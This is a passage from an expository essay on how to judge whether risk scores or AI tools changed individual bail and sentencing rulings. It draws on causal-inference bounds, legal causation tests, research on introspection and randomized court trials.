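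A judge's mention of a precedent doesn't prove that it influenced the ruling, either. Across the seven countries, judges convicted six percentage points more often with the precedent that most favoured conviction than with the one that most favoured acquittal. Among judges who discussed the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Spamann and colleagues call judicial opinions "at least problematic" as evidence of how judges think, partly because judges must project a certain image to keep their legitimacy.

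### Inferring weights from past rulings

Experiments need judges who agree to take part. Past rulings are easier to get, and researchers can use them to estimate how much weight judges give to each fact.

Suppose the judge in the detention case has ruled on 200 defendants. A researcher reads every file and records whether the defendant had missed a court date, whether the file carried a "high risk" label and what the judge decided. The judge detained 70 of the 100 defendants who had missed a date and 45 of the 100 who hadn't. A missed date seems to raise the chance of detention by 25 percentage points.

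But the defendants who had missed a date were also more likely to have the label. Eighty of them had it, compared with 30 of the others. The judge detained 80% of defendants with the label and 30% of those without it, whether or not they had missed a date. The 25-point gap therefore disappears when the researcher holds the label constant.

With a dozen facts instead of two, this kind of sorting leaves too few defendants in each group. Researchers then fit an equation, such as:

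detention score = starting value + *a* × (number of convictions) + *b* × (missed date) + *c* × (label)

The score is converted into a probability of detention, and a computer finds the weights, the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best reproduce the rulings. A careful researcher then checks whether the equation also predicts rulings that were not used to fit it, and compares the weights with what the judge claims to consider.

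Missed court dates may matter even though *b* would be about zero in this example. A missed date helps produce the label, which may in turn influence the judge, and *b* leaves out this indirect effect because it is estimated with the label held constant. To detect the effect, the researcher has to model what affects the label as well as what affects the ruling.

In *Analysis of the Sentencing System*, Konečni and Ebbesen (1982) built a causal model of this kind for San Diego County, California. Before each sentencing, a probation officer investigated the defendant and recommended a sentence. Judges said they weighed many features of each individual, but in the records, sentences could be predicted mostly from four facts: the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's criminal record, whether the defendant had been in jail or free while awaiting the outcome, and the officer's recommendation.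 The recommendation was the best predictor, and the other three facts seemed to affect the sentence largely through it.

In a 1979 article on the same research, Konečni and Ebbesen compared several ways of studying sentencing, including interviews, questionnaires, invented cases and real court files. The methods produced different results about which factors mattered. Invented cases may mislead researchers because judges reading a case on paper can give weight to details they would barely notice in a busy courtroom.

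A later study, *Probation Officers' Recommendations and Final Sentencing Outcomes* (Freiburger and Hilinski, 2011), also found a high level of agreement between recommendations and sentences. When judges departed from the recommendation, they usually chose a harsher sentence. The officer and the judge read about the same crime and the same record, so they might reach the same view separately. Officers may also learn what a particular judge likes and recommend that. Agreement therefore doesn't show that judges simply follow the officers. Studies of judges and risk scores face a similar ambiguity, because a score summarises facts that the judge can also see.

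The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found an even simpler pattern in English bail decisions. Magistrates, most of them volunteers without law degrees, are supposed to consider matters such as the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record and community ties. In a study published in 2003, Dhami analysed several hundred observed hearings in two London courts. In one court, a procedure with three questions, taken in order, reproduced about nine decisions in ten: whether the prosecution opposed bail or wanted conditions attached, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had. The first "yes" predicts that the magistrates will impose conditions or custody, and three "no" answers predict unconditional bail. This procedure did better than a model that added up all the available information.

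Dhami described the magistrates as passing the buck, and the pattern of their decisions fits that description. But magistrates who weighed everything carefully could have made nearly the same decisions, because prosecutors look at the charge and the record before they oppose bail, and careful magistrates would often agree with them.

Researchers can also miss a factor because they never thought to record it. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to address this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained an algorithm to predict, from arrest photographs alone, which defendants judges in a North Carolina county would jail. The photographs accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. To find out what the algorithm was detecting, they used software to alter faces so that the predicted chance of jail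 rose or fell, then asked people to describe the change. The descriptions pointed to grooming and fullness of face. Defendants who looked well groomed were less likely to be jailed, as were those with fuller faces. Race, age and the current charge did not account for these differences.

A judge would be unlikely to write "the defendant was badly groomed" in a detention ruling. Still, the study doesn't prove that grooming itself influences judges. A man who looks dishevelled in his arrest photograph may also have seemed drunk or confused in court, or have had no home to go to. A judge could properly take some of that into account, but the data may not record these facts. More data reduces this problem of omitted variables but can't rule it out.

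These methods describe a pattern across rulings and cannot explain a single ruling. In the invented example, the judge detained 80% of the defendants who had the same label as the 23-year-old, but that doesn't show whether the label settled his case. The judge released the other 20%, so something outside the equation also counted. Perhaps the judge detained him because his lawyer argued badly. When the data come from a whole courthouse, the weights may not describe any one judge. If half the judges always follow the label and half ignore it, the equation will show a moderate weight that describes none of them.

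Studies show that judges' general accounts of how they decide can be wrong. Ebbesen and Konečni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, reviewed evidence on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining. They concluded that the policies decision makers believe they follow differ from the ones that guide them, which are often simple.

### What people know about their own decisions

Judges could describe their decisions wrongly because they are hiding something or because they don't know what moved them. Psychologists have good evidence that this ignorance is common, at least among people in general. The best-known source is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was best. They picked the pair on the far right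 almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the knit or sheerness. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

In another study, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a foreign accent. Those who saw him behave coldly found his accent and mannerisms irritating, while those who saw him behave warmly mostly liked them. The students didn't think their feelings about the man had affected how they judged his accent. Some thought the accent had made them dislike him. Something similar may have happened with the two generals. A judge who disliked Vuković might sincerely have found the legal argument against him stronger, and then given that argument as the reason for the ruling.

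Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually can't observe what causes their judgements, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. The plausible cause is often the real one, in which case the report is correct. If the detention judge names the two convictions as the cause, that may well be right, but someone who had never met the judge would probably have given the same answer.

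Choice blindness experiments go further by getting people to explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained the choice, sometimes by citing a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have.

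In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions. People filled in a questionnaire, and a trick with the paper reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. A judge who reads a model's draft might similarly defend a ground for detention that had played no part at the hearing. But unlike judges, the participants had nothing at stake and no training in giving reasons. The study also shows only that people can produce a convincing explanation without a real choice behind it, not that their explanations of real choices are invented.

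Critics accepted many of these findings but thought Nisbett and Wilson had drawn too broad a conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that participants often could not have detected the effects they were asked about, because those effects appeared only when researchers compared two groups and each participant belonged to just one. The federal judges were in the same position, since no judge who read about Vuković could see how Horvat would have fared. Smith and Miller also suggested that people report more accurately on tasks that are new and interesting to them. If so, a judge may explain a ruling in a difficult, unusual case more accurately than one in a routine detention hearing.

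People can also know more about their judgements than they manage to put into words. In 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty inferred how much weight students had given each factor in a series of judgements, then showed each student a set of these weight profiles. A substantial number recognised their own, although people are usually poor at stating their weights from scratch. A judge who can't say how much the risk label counts might still recognise an accurate description of its influence.

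Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they do a task, but are less reliable when they reconstruct it later or explain why they did it. If they are right, a note the detention judge wrote during the hearing, such as "inclined to release, but marked high risk", would be better evidence than any answer the judge gave after an appeal. Such a note would still omit the label's influence if the judge had glanced at the label on the first page without consciously thinking about it.

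## Whether the tool changed the outcome of a single case

Even a judge who kept such a note saw the label, and can only guess how the hearing would have ended without it. Such a counterfactual is also the clearest way to define influence on an outcome. A tool changed the outcome of a case if the judge would have ruled differently without seeing its output.

Courts use the same kind of definition for injuries. When a patient sues over a drug's side effects, courts usually ask whether the patient would have stayed well "but for" the drug, as *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

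### What to compare the ruling with

"Had the judge not seen the output" is still vague, because it doesn't specify what the judge would have seen instead. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. If she hadn't taken two, she might have taken none, or three, or wrapped her head in a wet towel. In the detention case, the first page of the file might have had a blank space instead of "high risk", or the words "medium risk", or a probation officer's opinion. The judge might have released the man after seeing a blank and detained him after reading the officer's opinion. A claim that the label changed the outcome therefore has to name the alternative, which here is a file with no score.

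Everything that happened before the judge opened the file stays the same in this comparison. If the prosecutor asked for detention only because of the label, the prosecutor still asks for it. So seeing the label may have made no difference to the judge's ruling, even though the man would have gone home if the county had never bought the tool.

The outcome must be defined just as carefully. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The outcome could be diabetes at any time or diabetes within a year of stopping the drug, and whether the drug caused it may depend on which is meant. "Detention" could likewise mean a night in jail or jail until trial. Here it means jail until trial, and the alternative is release.

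### Why one case never shows both rulings

The judge saw the label and detained the man, so nobody can observe how the same hearing would have ended without the label. Repeating the hearing without it would not settle the question, because the same judge would remember the label and a different judge might have ruled differently anyway. Dawid and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Holland, call this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of statistical causality.

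An average effect doesn't show whether the tool changed the outcome of a single case. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. That is enough for Ann to decide whether to take one. But if she takes it and her headache goes away, the trial can't show whether she would have recovered anyway. Similarly, a risk tool's average effect can help a county decide whether to buy it, but can't show whether the tool changed the ruling for the man in jail.

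The court in the Lipitor case required the women who sued to prove separately that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused their own. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and it found the individual claim unproven for the two women whose cases it examined closely.

### The probability of necessity

Averages still limit what the answer can be. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without an event, given that both occurred. For a risk tool, it is the chance that a defendant detained by a judge who saw the tool's output would have been released if the judge had not seen it.

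Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can pin this number down. Suppose a county takes all defendants whom the tool rates "high risk" and lets chance decide which judges see the label. The two groups of defendants should then be alike apart from luck. Let *p* be the share whom judges detain with the label and *q* the share whom they detain without it. The probability of necessity (PN) must lie in this range:

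max(0, (*p* − *q*)/*p*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *q*)/*p*)

Suppose judges detain 80% of defendants with the label and 40% without it, so *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. The range is 0.50 to 0.75. To see why, imagine we knew both rulings for each of 100 defendants. Judges would detain 80 of them with the label, but without it they would detain 40 and release 60.

The label must have turned release into detention for at least 40 of the 80 people detained (0.50), because the total rose from 40 to 80. It can't have done so for more than 60 of them (0.75), because only 60 people would have gone free without it. If it did so for 60, it must also have kept 20 others out of jail, because the total rose by only 40.

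Now suppose judges detain half the defendants with the label and half without it, so that *p* = *q* = 0.5. The average effect is zero, and the range runs from 0 to 1. The table shows how the 100 defendants divide at each end of both ranges.

| Defendants out of 100 | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4, lowest PN | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4, highest PN | *p* = *q* = 0.5, lowest PN | *p* = *q* = 0.5, highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
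| Detained either way | 40 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Detained only with the label | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Detained only without the label | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Released either way | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The trial would report the same two percentages whether the label changed none of the 100 rulings or all of them, as the last two columns show. Real judges are unlikely to change every ruling because of the label. But if it caused ten detentions and prevented ten others, the average effect would still be zero, and one in five of the people detained with the label would have been released without it.

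Measured average effects tend to be small. *Man and machine* (2026) describes the effect of algorithmic advice in laboratory studies as modest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found little overall effect in early data from a court trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, but it found tentative signs that the tool made a judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Shifts like these partly cancel out in an average. Based on the trial's published counts, the probability of necessity for a defendant who had to post cash bail could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.

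The range shrinks to a single number if the label never moves a judge towards release, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The "detained only without the label" row is then empty, and the probability of necessity is exactly (*p* − *q*)/*p*, which is 0.50 in the first example and 0 in the second. The assumption seems plausible for a "high risk" label, though a judge who distrusts the tool might react against it. It is clearly wrong for a tool as a whole, since a "low risk" label is supposed to move judges towards release. A trial could refute the assumption by finding that judges detain fewer people with the label, but it could never confirm it, because that would require seeing both rulings for the same defendant.

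### From the group to one defendant

In most civil lawsuits, the claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. Some American courts have held that a claimant can do this by showing that the exposure at least doubled the risk. Mathematically, it is enough for *p* to be more than twice *q*, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity is then above one half. In the detention example, with 0.8 and 0.4, the lower limit is exactly one half. According to *Causality and Association* (2007), other courts don't treat doubling as a strict requirement. This is mathematically justified, because the probability of necessity could be 1 even when *p* and *q* are equal and the risk has not risen at all.

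The answer also depends on which other defendants the man is compared with. Suppose half of the 100 had missed a court date, and judges detain 90% of that half with the label and 70% without it. For the other half, the figures are 70% and 10%. The overall rates are still 80% and 40%. The probability that the label made the difference is now between 0.22 and 0.33 for someone who had missed a date, like the 23-year-old, and between 0.86 and 1 for the others. The label probably did not make the difference in his case, although the overall rates put the probability at 0.5 or higher.

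This may not be the right place to stop dividing the cases. His job, his sister, the closed shop and the judge's habits might matter too. But each further division leaves fewer cases to count, which makes the percentages less reliable.

Dawid and colleagues show that data on a step between cause and effect can also narrow the range. In one of their examples, such data lower the top of the range from 1 to 0.76 and leave the bottom at 0.60. In court, that step might be whether judges open the page with the label on it. If evidence showed that this judge never opened it, the probability would drop to zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure.

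The formula needs a different form when judges choose whether to look at the score, since they may look mainly in doubtful cases. Combining a trial with ordinary court data can then show more than either does alone. Suppose the trial shows that judges would detain 400 of every 1,000 defendants without the score. In ordinary practice, judges leave the score unopened in 500 of every 1,000 cases and detain 300 of those defendants. Only 100 of the other 500 defendants would therefore be detained without the score. If judges detain 350 of those 500, the score must have changed the outcome in at least 250 of the 350 detentions, or 71%. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit over a deadly drug, trial data alone put the lower limit on the probability that the drug caused the death at 0.125, and adding data on people who chose the drug freely raises it to 1.

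All these numbers depend on the trial's rates holding in ordinary courtrooms. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to recommendations when more of their cases carry one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows the label in half the cases might underestimate its effect in a court that shows it in all of them.

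Counting defendants also assumes that, without the label, the judge definitely would or would not have released each one. The decision may instead have been partly chance, and Dawid and Musio describe models that allow for this. If each of the 100 defendants had a 40% chance of detention without the label, and chance in the imagined hearing was independent of chance in the real one, the probability of necessity would be 0.60 for every defendant. No data can check the assumption of independence.

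Dawid and colleagues end by sympathizing with a judge who must decide what is more likely than not when the best evidence only puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone reconstructing a ruling will often face the same problem.

### Two causes that were each enough

The probability of necessity is the chance of passing the but-for test, so it shares that test's main weakness. If the judge weighed both the convictions and the label, and either alone was enough to detain the man, neither passes the test. In the count of 100, he then belongs with those "detained either way", along with people whose judges barely glanced at the label. A low probability of necessity therefore doesn't show that the label played no part. Similarly, when a court finds that a score was not decisive, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in the *Loomis* case, the score may still have contributed to the ruling.

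Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, each big enough to have done it alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the destruction. Wright's alternative, which builds on work by Hart and Honoré, is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

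One such set for the detention contains the label, the judge's belief that high-risk defendants belong in jail, the prosecutor's request and a law that permits detention. Without the label, the other items are not enough to produce the detention, so the label is a cause. Another set contains the convictions instead of the label, so the convictions are also a cause.

The test should give a different result if the judge saw the label and decided at once, without considering the convictions. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks a deadly poison but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison would have killed the victim, but the process by which it kills was never completed. Similarly, the convictions could have led to detention only if the judge had considered them.

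Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, doubt that the test can deliver this result. They discuss a ship stopped by a collapsed bridge when a second bridge further upriver has also collapsed. The second collapse guarantees that the ship won't arrive, so it seems to pass the test even though the ship never got near it. To rule it out, we must already know which collapse stopped the ship, and then the test is close to circular as a definition of causation. This is a serious problem for a definition, but less so for someone investigating a ruling. The investigator can still use the test to identify what to find out, which is whether the judge actually weighed the convictions, though the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

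Fumerton and Kress also point out that a sufficient set has to guarantee the outcome, so the sufficiency test can miss a cause when chance is involved. If someone plants a bomb that goes off at a random moment, planting it caused the explosion but did not guarantee it. The but-for test correctly identifies planting the bomb as a cause. Judges may be unpredictable in the same way. One could relax "sufficient" to mean "enough to make detention very likely", but the sufficiency test would no longer give a clear yes or no.

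A label may also add weight to a decision that had enough support without it. Suppose detention requires two units of concern, and the convictions supply two and the label supplies one. The label is then neither necessary nor sufficient for detention. Wright would count it as a cause, because its one unit and one of the units from the convictions together make the required two. Puppe would not, because the convictions were sufficient by themselves. Courts have moved somewhat toward Wright's view. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in a 2021 insurance case that a factor can be a cause without being either necessary or sufficient. Wright's view suits a defendant who wants to contest everything that counted against him, but it makes nearly everything the judge weighed a cause.

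### New reasons for the same outcome

In the original version of the detention case, the man would have gone to jail even if the judge had not used the language model, so the model fails the but-for test. It also fails the NESS test, because the judge had already decided to detain him before the model wrote anything.

A lawyer might reply that without the model there would have been a different ruling, one that did not rest on the missed court date. Fumerton and Kress consider a similar reply, that a man shot just as poison kills him would not have died in that way without the bullet. They reject it because describing the death in full detail makes almost anything a cause, even the tiny gravitational pull of a passer-by on the bullet. Wright and Puppe add that the law is concerned with a particular injury, which does not include most details of how it came about.

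Unlike such details, the reasons in a ruling are what the defendant has to attack on appeal, so it makes sense to ask separately what caused the detention and what caused the reasons. By either test, the model caused the reasons but not the detention.

### A tool that directs the judge's attention

An AI summary that leaves out the hospital letter can influence the judge without giving any advice. By the but-for test, the summary changed the outcome if the judge would otherwise have read the letter and released the man. Without the summary, the judge might have read the whole file, skimmed it or asked a clerk to summarise it, and the clerk might have missed the letter too. Wright and Puppe complain that counterfactuals invite this kind of speculation, such as whether a speeding driver, had he not been speeding, would have been driving at the limit or playing golf.

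The NESS test avoids the question of what the judge would have done, but it counts too many things as causes. The judge's ignorance of the letter was a necessary part of what led to detention, but so were the defence lawyer's failure to mention it and the fact that no clerk flagged it. Fumerton and Kress describe a railwayman who fails to pull a switch, after which two trains collide. By the NESS test, the fact that Bill Gates was not there watching him is equally a cause of the collision. They conclude that the law has to narrow the list by asking who was responsible for what. A summary tool that a court bought to keep judges from missing things is a better candidate for the narrowed list than most other causes.

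A summary can also bring a fact to the judge's attention. If its first line mentions the missed court date and the judge detains the man for that reason, both the summary and the missed date may pass the but-for test, because the missed date influenced the judge through the summary. Dawid and colleagues note that the probabilities of different causes can therefore add up to more than 1. If the missed date was 90% likely to have been necessary, the probability that the summary was necessary could still be higher than 10%.

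### A score built from facts the judge also saw

The missed court date could influence the judge in two ways, directly from the file and through the two points that lifted the man's score over the cut-off. Suppose this judge would detain anyone who had the label or had missed a date. Without the label, the man would still go to jail because of the missed date. If he had not missed the date, he would have had four points and no label, and the judge would have released him. So the missed date passes the but-for test and the label fails it. The label is also a cause under the NESS test, since it was enough for this judge to detain him.

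The label can change a decision even if it only repeats what the judge already knew. A judge who gives the missed date some weight, then adds more weight for the label without realising that it already includes the missed date, has counted the same fact twice. If neither the date nor the label was enough alone to produce the ruling, but together they were, the label passes both tests.

In the Dane County trial, the judge received either a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them, or no printout. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of the whole printout. In some cases, the judge may have reacted to an old conviction on the printout that nobody had mentioned at the hearing. To isolate the effect of the score, the trial would have needed a third group of cases, in which the judge received the criminal history without the score.

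## What field and laboratory studies show about judges who use AI tools

Even without that third group, the Dane County trial is one of the few that randomized whether a working judge saw a risk score. Most other studies compare rulings before and after a court adopted a tool, and newer experiments test language models.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk in Dane County numbered new cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer cases into one group. At the first hearing, the judge chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail. In early data covering 1,891 cases, Imai and colleagues counted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the printout and 705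 in the 948 cases with it.

On these totals, the tool seems to have done nothing. But staff had worked out its recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this to sort a slightly updated version of the data. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail, judge without printout | Cash bail, judge with printout |
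|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

With the printout, the judge imposed cash bail less often where the tool advised against it and more often where the tool advised it, so the overall rate barely changed. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so chance would rarely produce one as large.

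*Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the tool's recommendations ruled as it recommended 70% of the time. The rulings of a judge who had never heard of the tool would have matched its recommendations about as often, so the tool did not cause most of that agreement.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports final results in the same direction as the early data, with modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of that difference came from orders to post $500 or less. For a defendant in this group who had to post cash, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is about 0.24, compared with 0.02 for all defendants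 in the early data. The study found no average effect on the number of days people spent in jail before trial.

Danser and colleagues also mention that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had access to the printout whenever the judge did. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving all three access to the score, and it can't isolate the effect of the judge seeing it. If a prosecutor asked for cash bail because of the score and the judge agreed, that counts as an effect of the tool, even if the judge never looked at the printout.

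The early analyses also used only each person's first case. According to *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), 968 of the 4,445 people in an extended dataset had at least two cases, and leaving out the later ones makes the results harder to generalise. A score might influence a judge less when the court already knows the defendant.

Decision-makers occasionally say that a tool influenced them. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. Asmus, who presided, called it "a close call" and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The remark is better evidence of what caused this ruling than any average across cases, but it doesn't prove that Asmus would have set cash bail without the tool, since a close call could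 have gone either way.

### How a judge can override a tool and still be influenced by it

Judges often reject what these tools recommend, but a larger trial in four Utah counties shows that the recommendations can still influence them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in which judges were randomly assigned to receive or not receive the same kind of assessment. Judges imposed cash bail when the tool recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the assessment and 46.1% of all cases with it. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended release, that works out to about 80% facing cash bail when the judge couldn't see the recommendation and 72% when the judge could.

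The Utah judges rejected nearly three in four of the release recommendations they saw, but they still spared about eight more defendants in every hundred than they would have without them. The override rate measures how often rulings differ from the recommendations, so it doesn't measure influence, which depends on how often rulings differ from what the judges would have decided alone.

A judge who overrides the tool's recommendation in a case may still have been influenced by it. For example, a judge who requires cash bail despite a recommendation of release might set a smaller amount than they would have without the recommendation.

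The Utah trial also suits reconstruction better than the Dane County one because the judges decided from paper files and the researchers obtained the materials the judges saw. With no hearing and no lawyers' arguments, an effect is very unlikely to have come through a prosecutor's speech.

Tools have moved decisions in both directions elsewhere, too. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews a third trial, from Polk County, Iowa, where the assessment led to more releases without payment and also to more high bonds. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that incarceration did not detectably fall. The 2019 version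 of the paper reports longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores.

The Virginia judges were systematically more lenient than the tool recommended towards young defendants and harsher towards black defendants. The tool may therefore have influenced rulings much less for a 23-year-old than for a 50-year-old with the same score. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on Virginia and Kentucky also describes "tremendous variation" between judges in how closely they follow the tools.

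For reconstructing a ruling, the size of a study matters less than whose decisions it covers. The early Dane County data came from one judge, which limits what they show about judges in general. But someone reconstructing a ruling by that judge would learn more from them than from a study of a hundred other judges.

### How large the effects are overall

*Man and machine*, the 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It cites a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 studies and found a small fall in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63 (1 would mean no difference). But about half of those studies had serious weaknesses. For instance, some courts had introduced other reforms at the same time as the tool. Nielsen and colleagues note that the effect was no longer statistically significant without the weaker studies.

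"Modest" seems a fair description of the average. But the review relies heavily on what it calls a null result in Dane County. That result, from the interim data, was that the judge's error rates in predicting who would reoffend or miss court were about the same with the printout as without it. The judge's decisions could still have changed, and the final Dane County data show that some did.

Travis County, Texas, doesn't fit the description either. In January 2013, it went from giving judges no risk assessments to providing them for 75% of defendants. Researchers compared cases just before and after the change and found more release without payment and less detention before trial. A tool's effect may also depend on how long it has been in use, since the review reports that the Virginia score's influence on sentences declined over the years.

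Laboratory studies can record the same person's answer before and after the advice, which courts can't do. In one study in the review, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing what an algorithm advised. This method comes close to showing what one person would decide in the same case with and without the advice. But people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so the method may understate the effect on a judge who sees the label on the first page, before forming an answer.

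### Recommendations that protect the judge from blame

A tool might sway a judge by providing information, for example that people with a certain record often miss court. Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a tool's recommendation can also have an effect of its own. Judges there already had risk scores when a new policy added recommendations in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the risk scores.

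According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, defendants with 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, those with 6 to 13 as moderate and those with 14 to 24 as high. After June 2011, a new policy recommended no money bail for the low and moderate groups. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are nearly alike, but the policy recommended leniency only for those with 13. The two groups had different risk labels before the policy too, so Albright measured how much the gap between them grew.

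The policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some may previously have ignored. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the upper boundary by 30% to 40%. For example, if judges would have spared 30 of every 100 such defendants from money bail without the recommendation, they would spare 39 to 42 with it.

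This effect is large, although the American Constitution Society's brief reports that reform in the state had little or no effect on incarceration. The first finding is about the type of bail a judge sets, while the second is about who ends up in jail. Albright's adjusted estimate also covers only cases near the boundary, so it provides little information about a defendant with 24 points.

The judges had the same predictions before and after the change, so new information can't easily explain the effect. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges' reputations. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended leniency. An earlier version of the paper by Albright (2024) calls this "reputational cover". In the detention case, the same mechanism would work against the defendant, because releasing a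 man whose file is marked "high risk" exposes the judge to criticism that would not arise if the file had no risk rating.

Some judges may instead have complied because the recommendations came with an official policy and they thought they were supposed to. Still, two other studies suggest that judges consider how a decision will look. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame would explain this, but so would a general wish to seem tough at election time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in American criminal courts using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure.

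If Albright is right, a label can change a ruling without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. A judge later asked whether the label made the defendant seem more dangerous could honestly answer no, so an investigator would also have to ask whether the label made release seem harder to defend.

### Anchoring, and whether people notice it

A score can also influence judges through anchoring, even if it tells them nothing useful. *Man and machine* lists several experiments in which judges and jurors moved their decisions towards a number they had seen. In one, from 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Although the participants could see that the number came from dice, those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, while those who rolled a three gave about five.

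A risk score's effect is harder to study because the score reflects facts that the judge ought to consider. Calculation errors help to separate the effect of a score from the effect of those facts. Albright describes a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues of errors in calculating the sentences that official guidelines recommend. These errors changed the recommendation without changing the crime or the defendant's record, and sentences were still affected, whether the recommendation was too high or too low. Anyone investigating one ruling should therefore check the arithmetic behind the score. If a clerk had given the 23-year-old two points too many, his record could not justify any effect those points had on the ruling.

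It is less clear whether people notice this kind of influence. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a real house and estimate its value, using information packs that gave different asking prices. The asking price influenced the agents' estimates nearly as much as it influenced those of business students. The students were fairly willing to admit using it, but the agents mostly denied it. Experience had given the agents a professional account of how they worked that did not include the asking price.

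Judges' explanations may also include factors that did not affect their rulings. *Man and machine* cites research on trademark disputes, in which US federal courts consider as many as thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Only the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the products seemed to affect the results. The two examples make it plausible that judges overlook a score's influence, but neither involves an AI tool, so they don't show how often this happens.

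A more direct test would be a trial like Utah's that also asked judges, after each ruling, whether the recommendation had made a difference. If they said yes in two of every hundred cases, but comparing the groups showed that the recommendation had changed at least eight, judges would have failed to notice or report at least six of those changes. The Dane County and Utah analyses compare decisions but don't include judges' own accounts of which ones the tool changed.

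### How the design of a trial changes the measured effect

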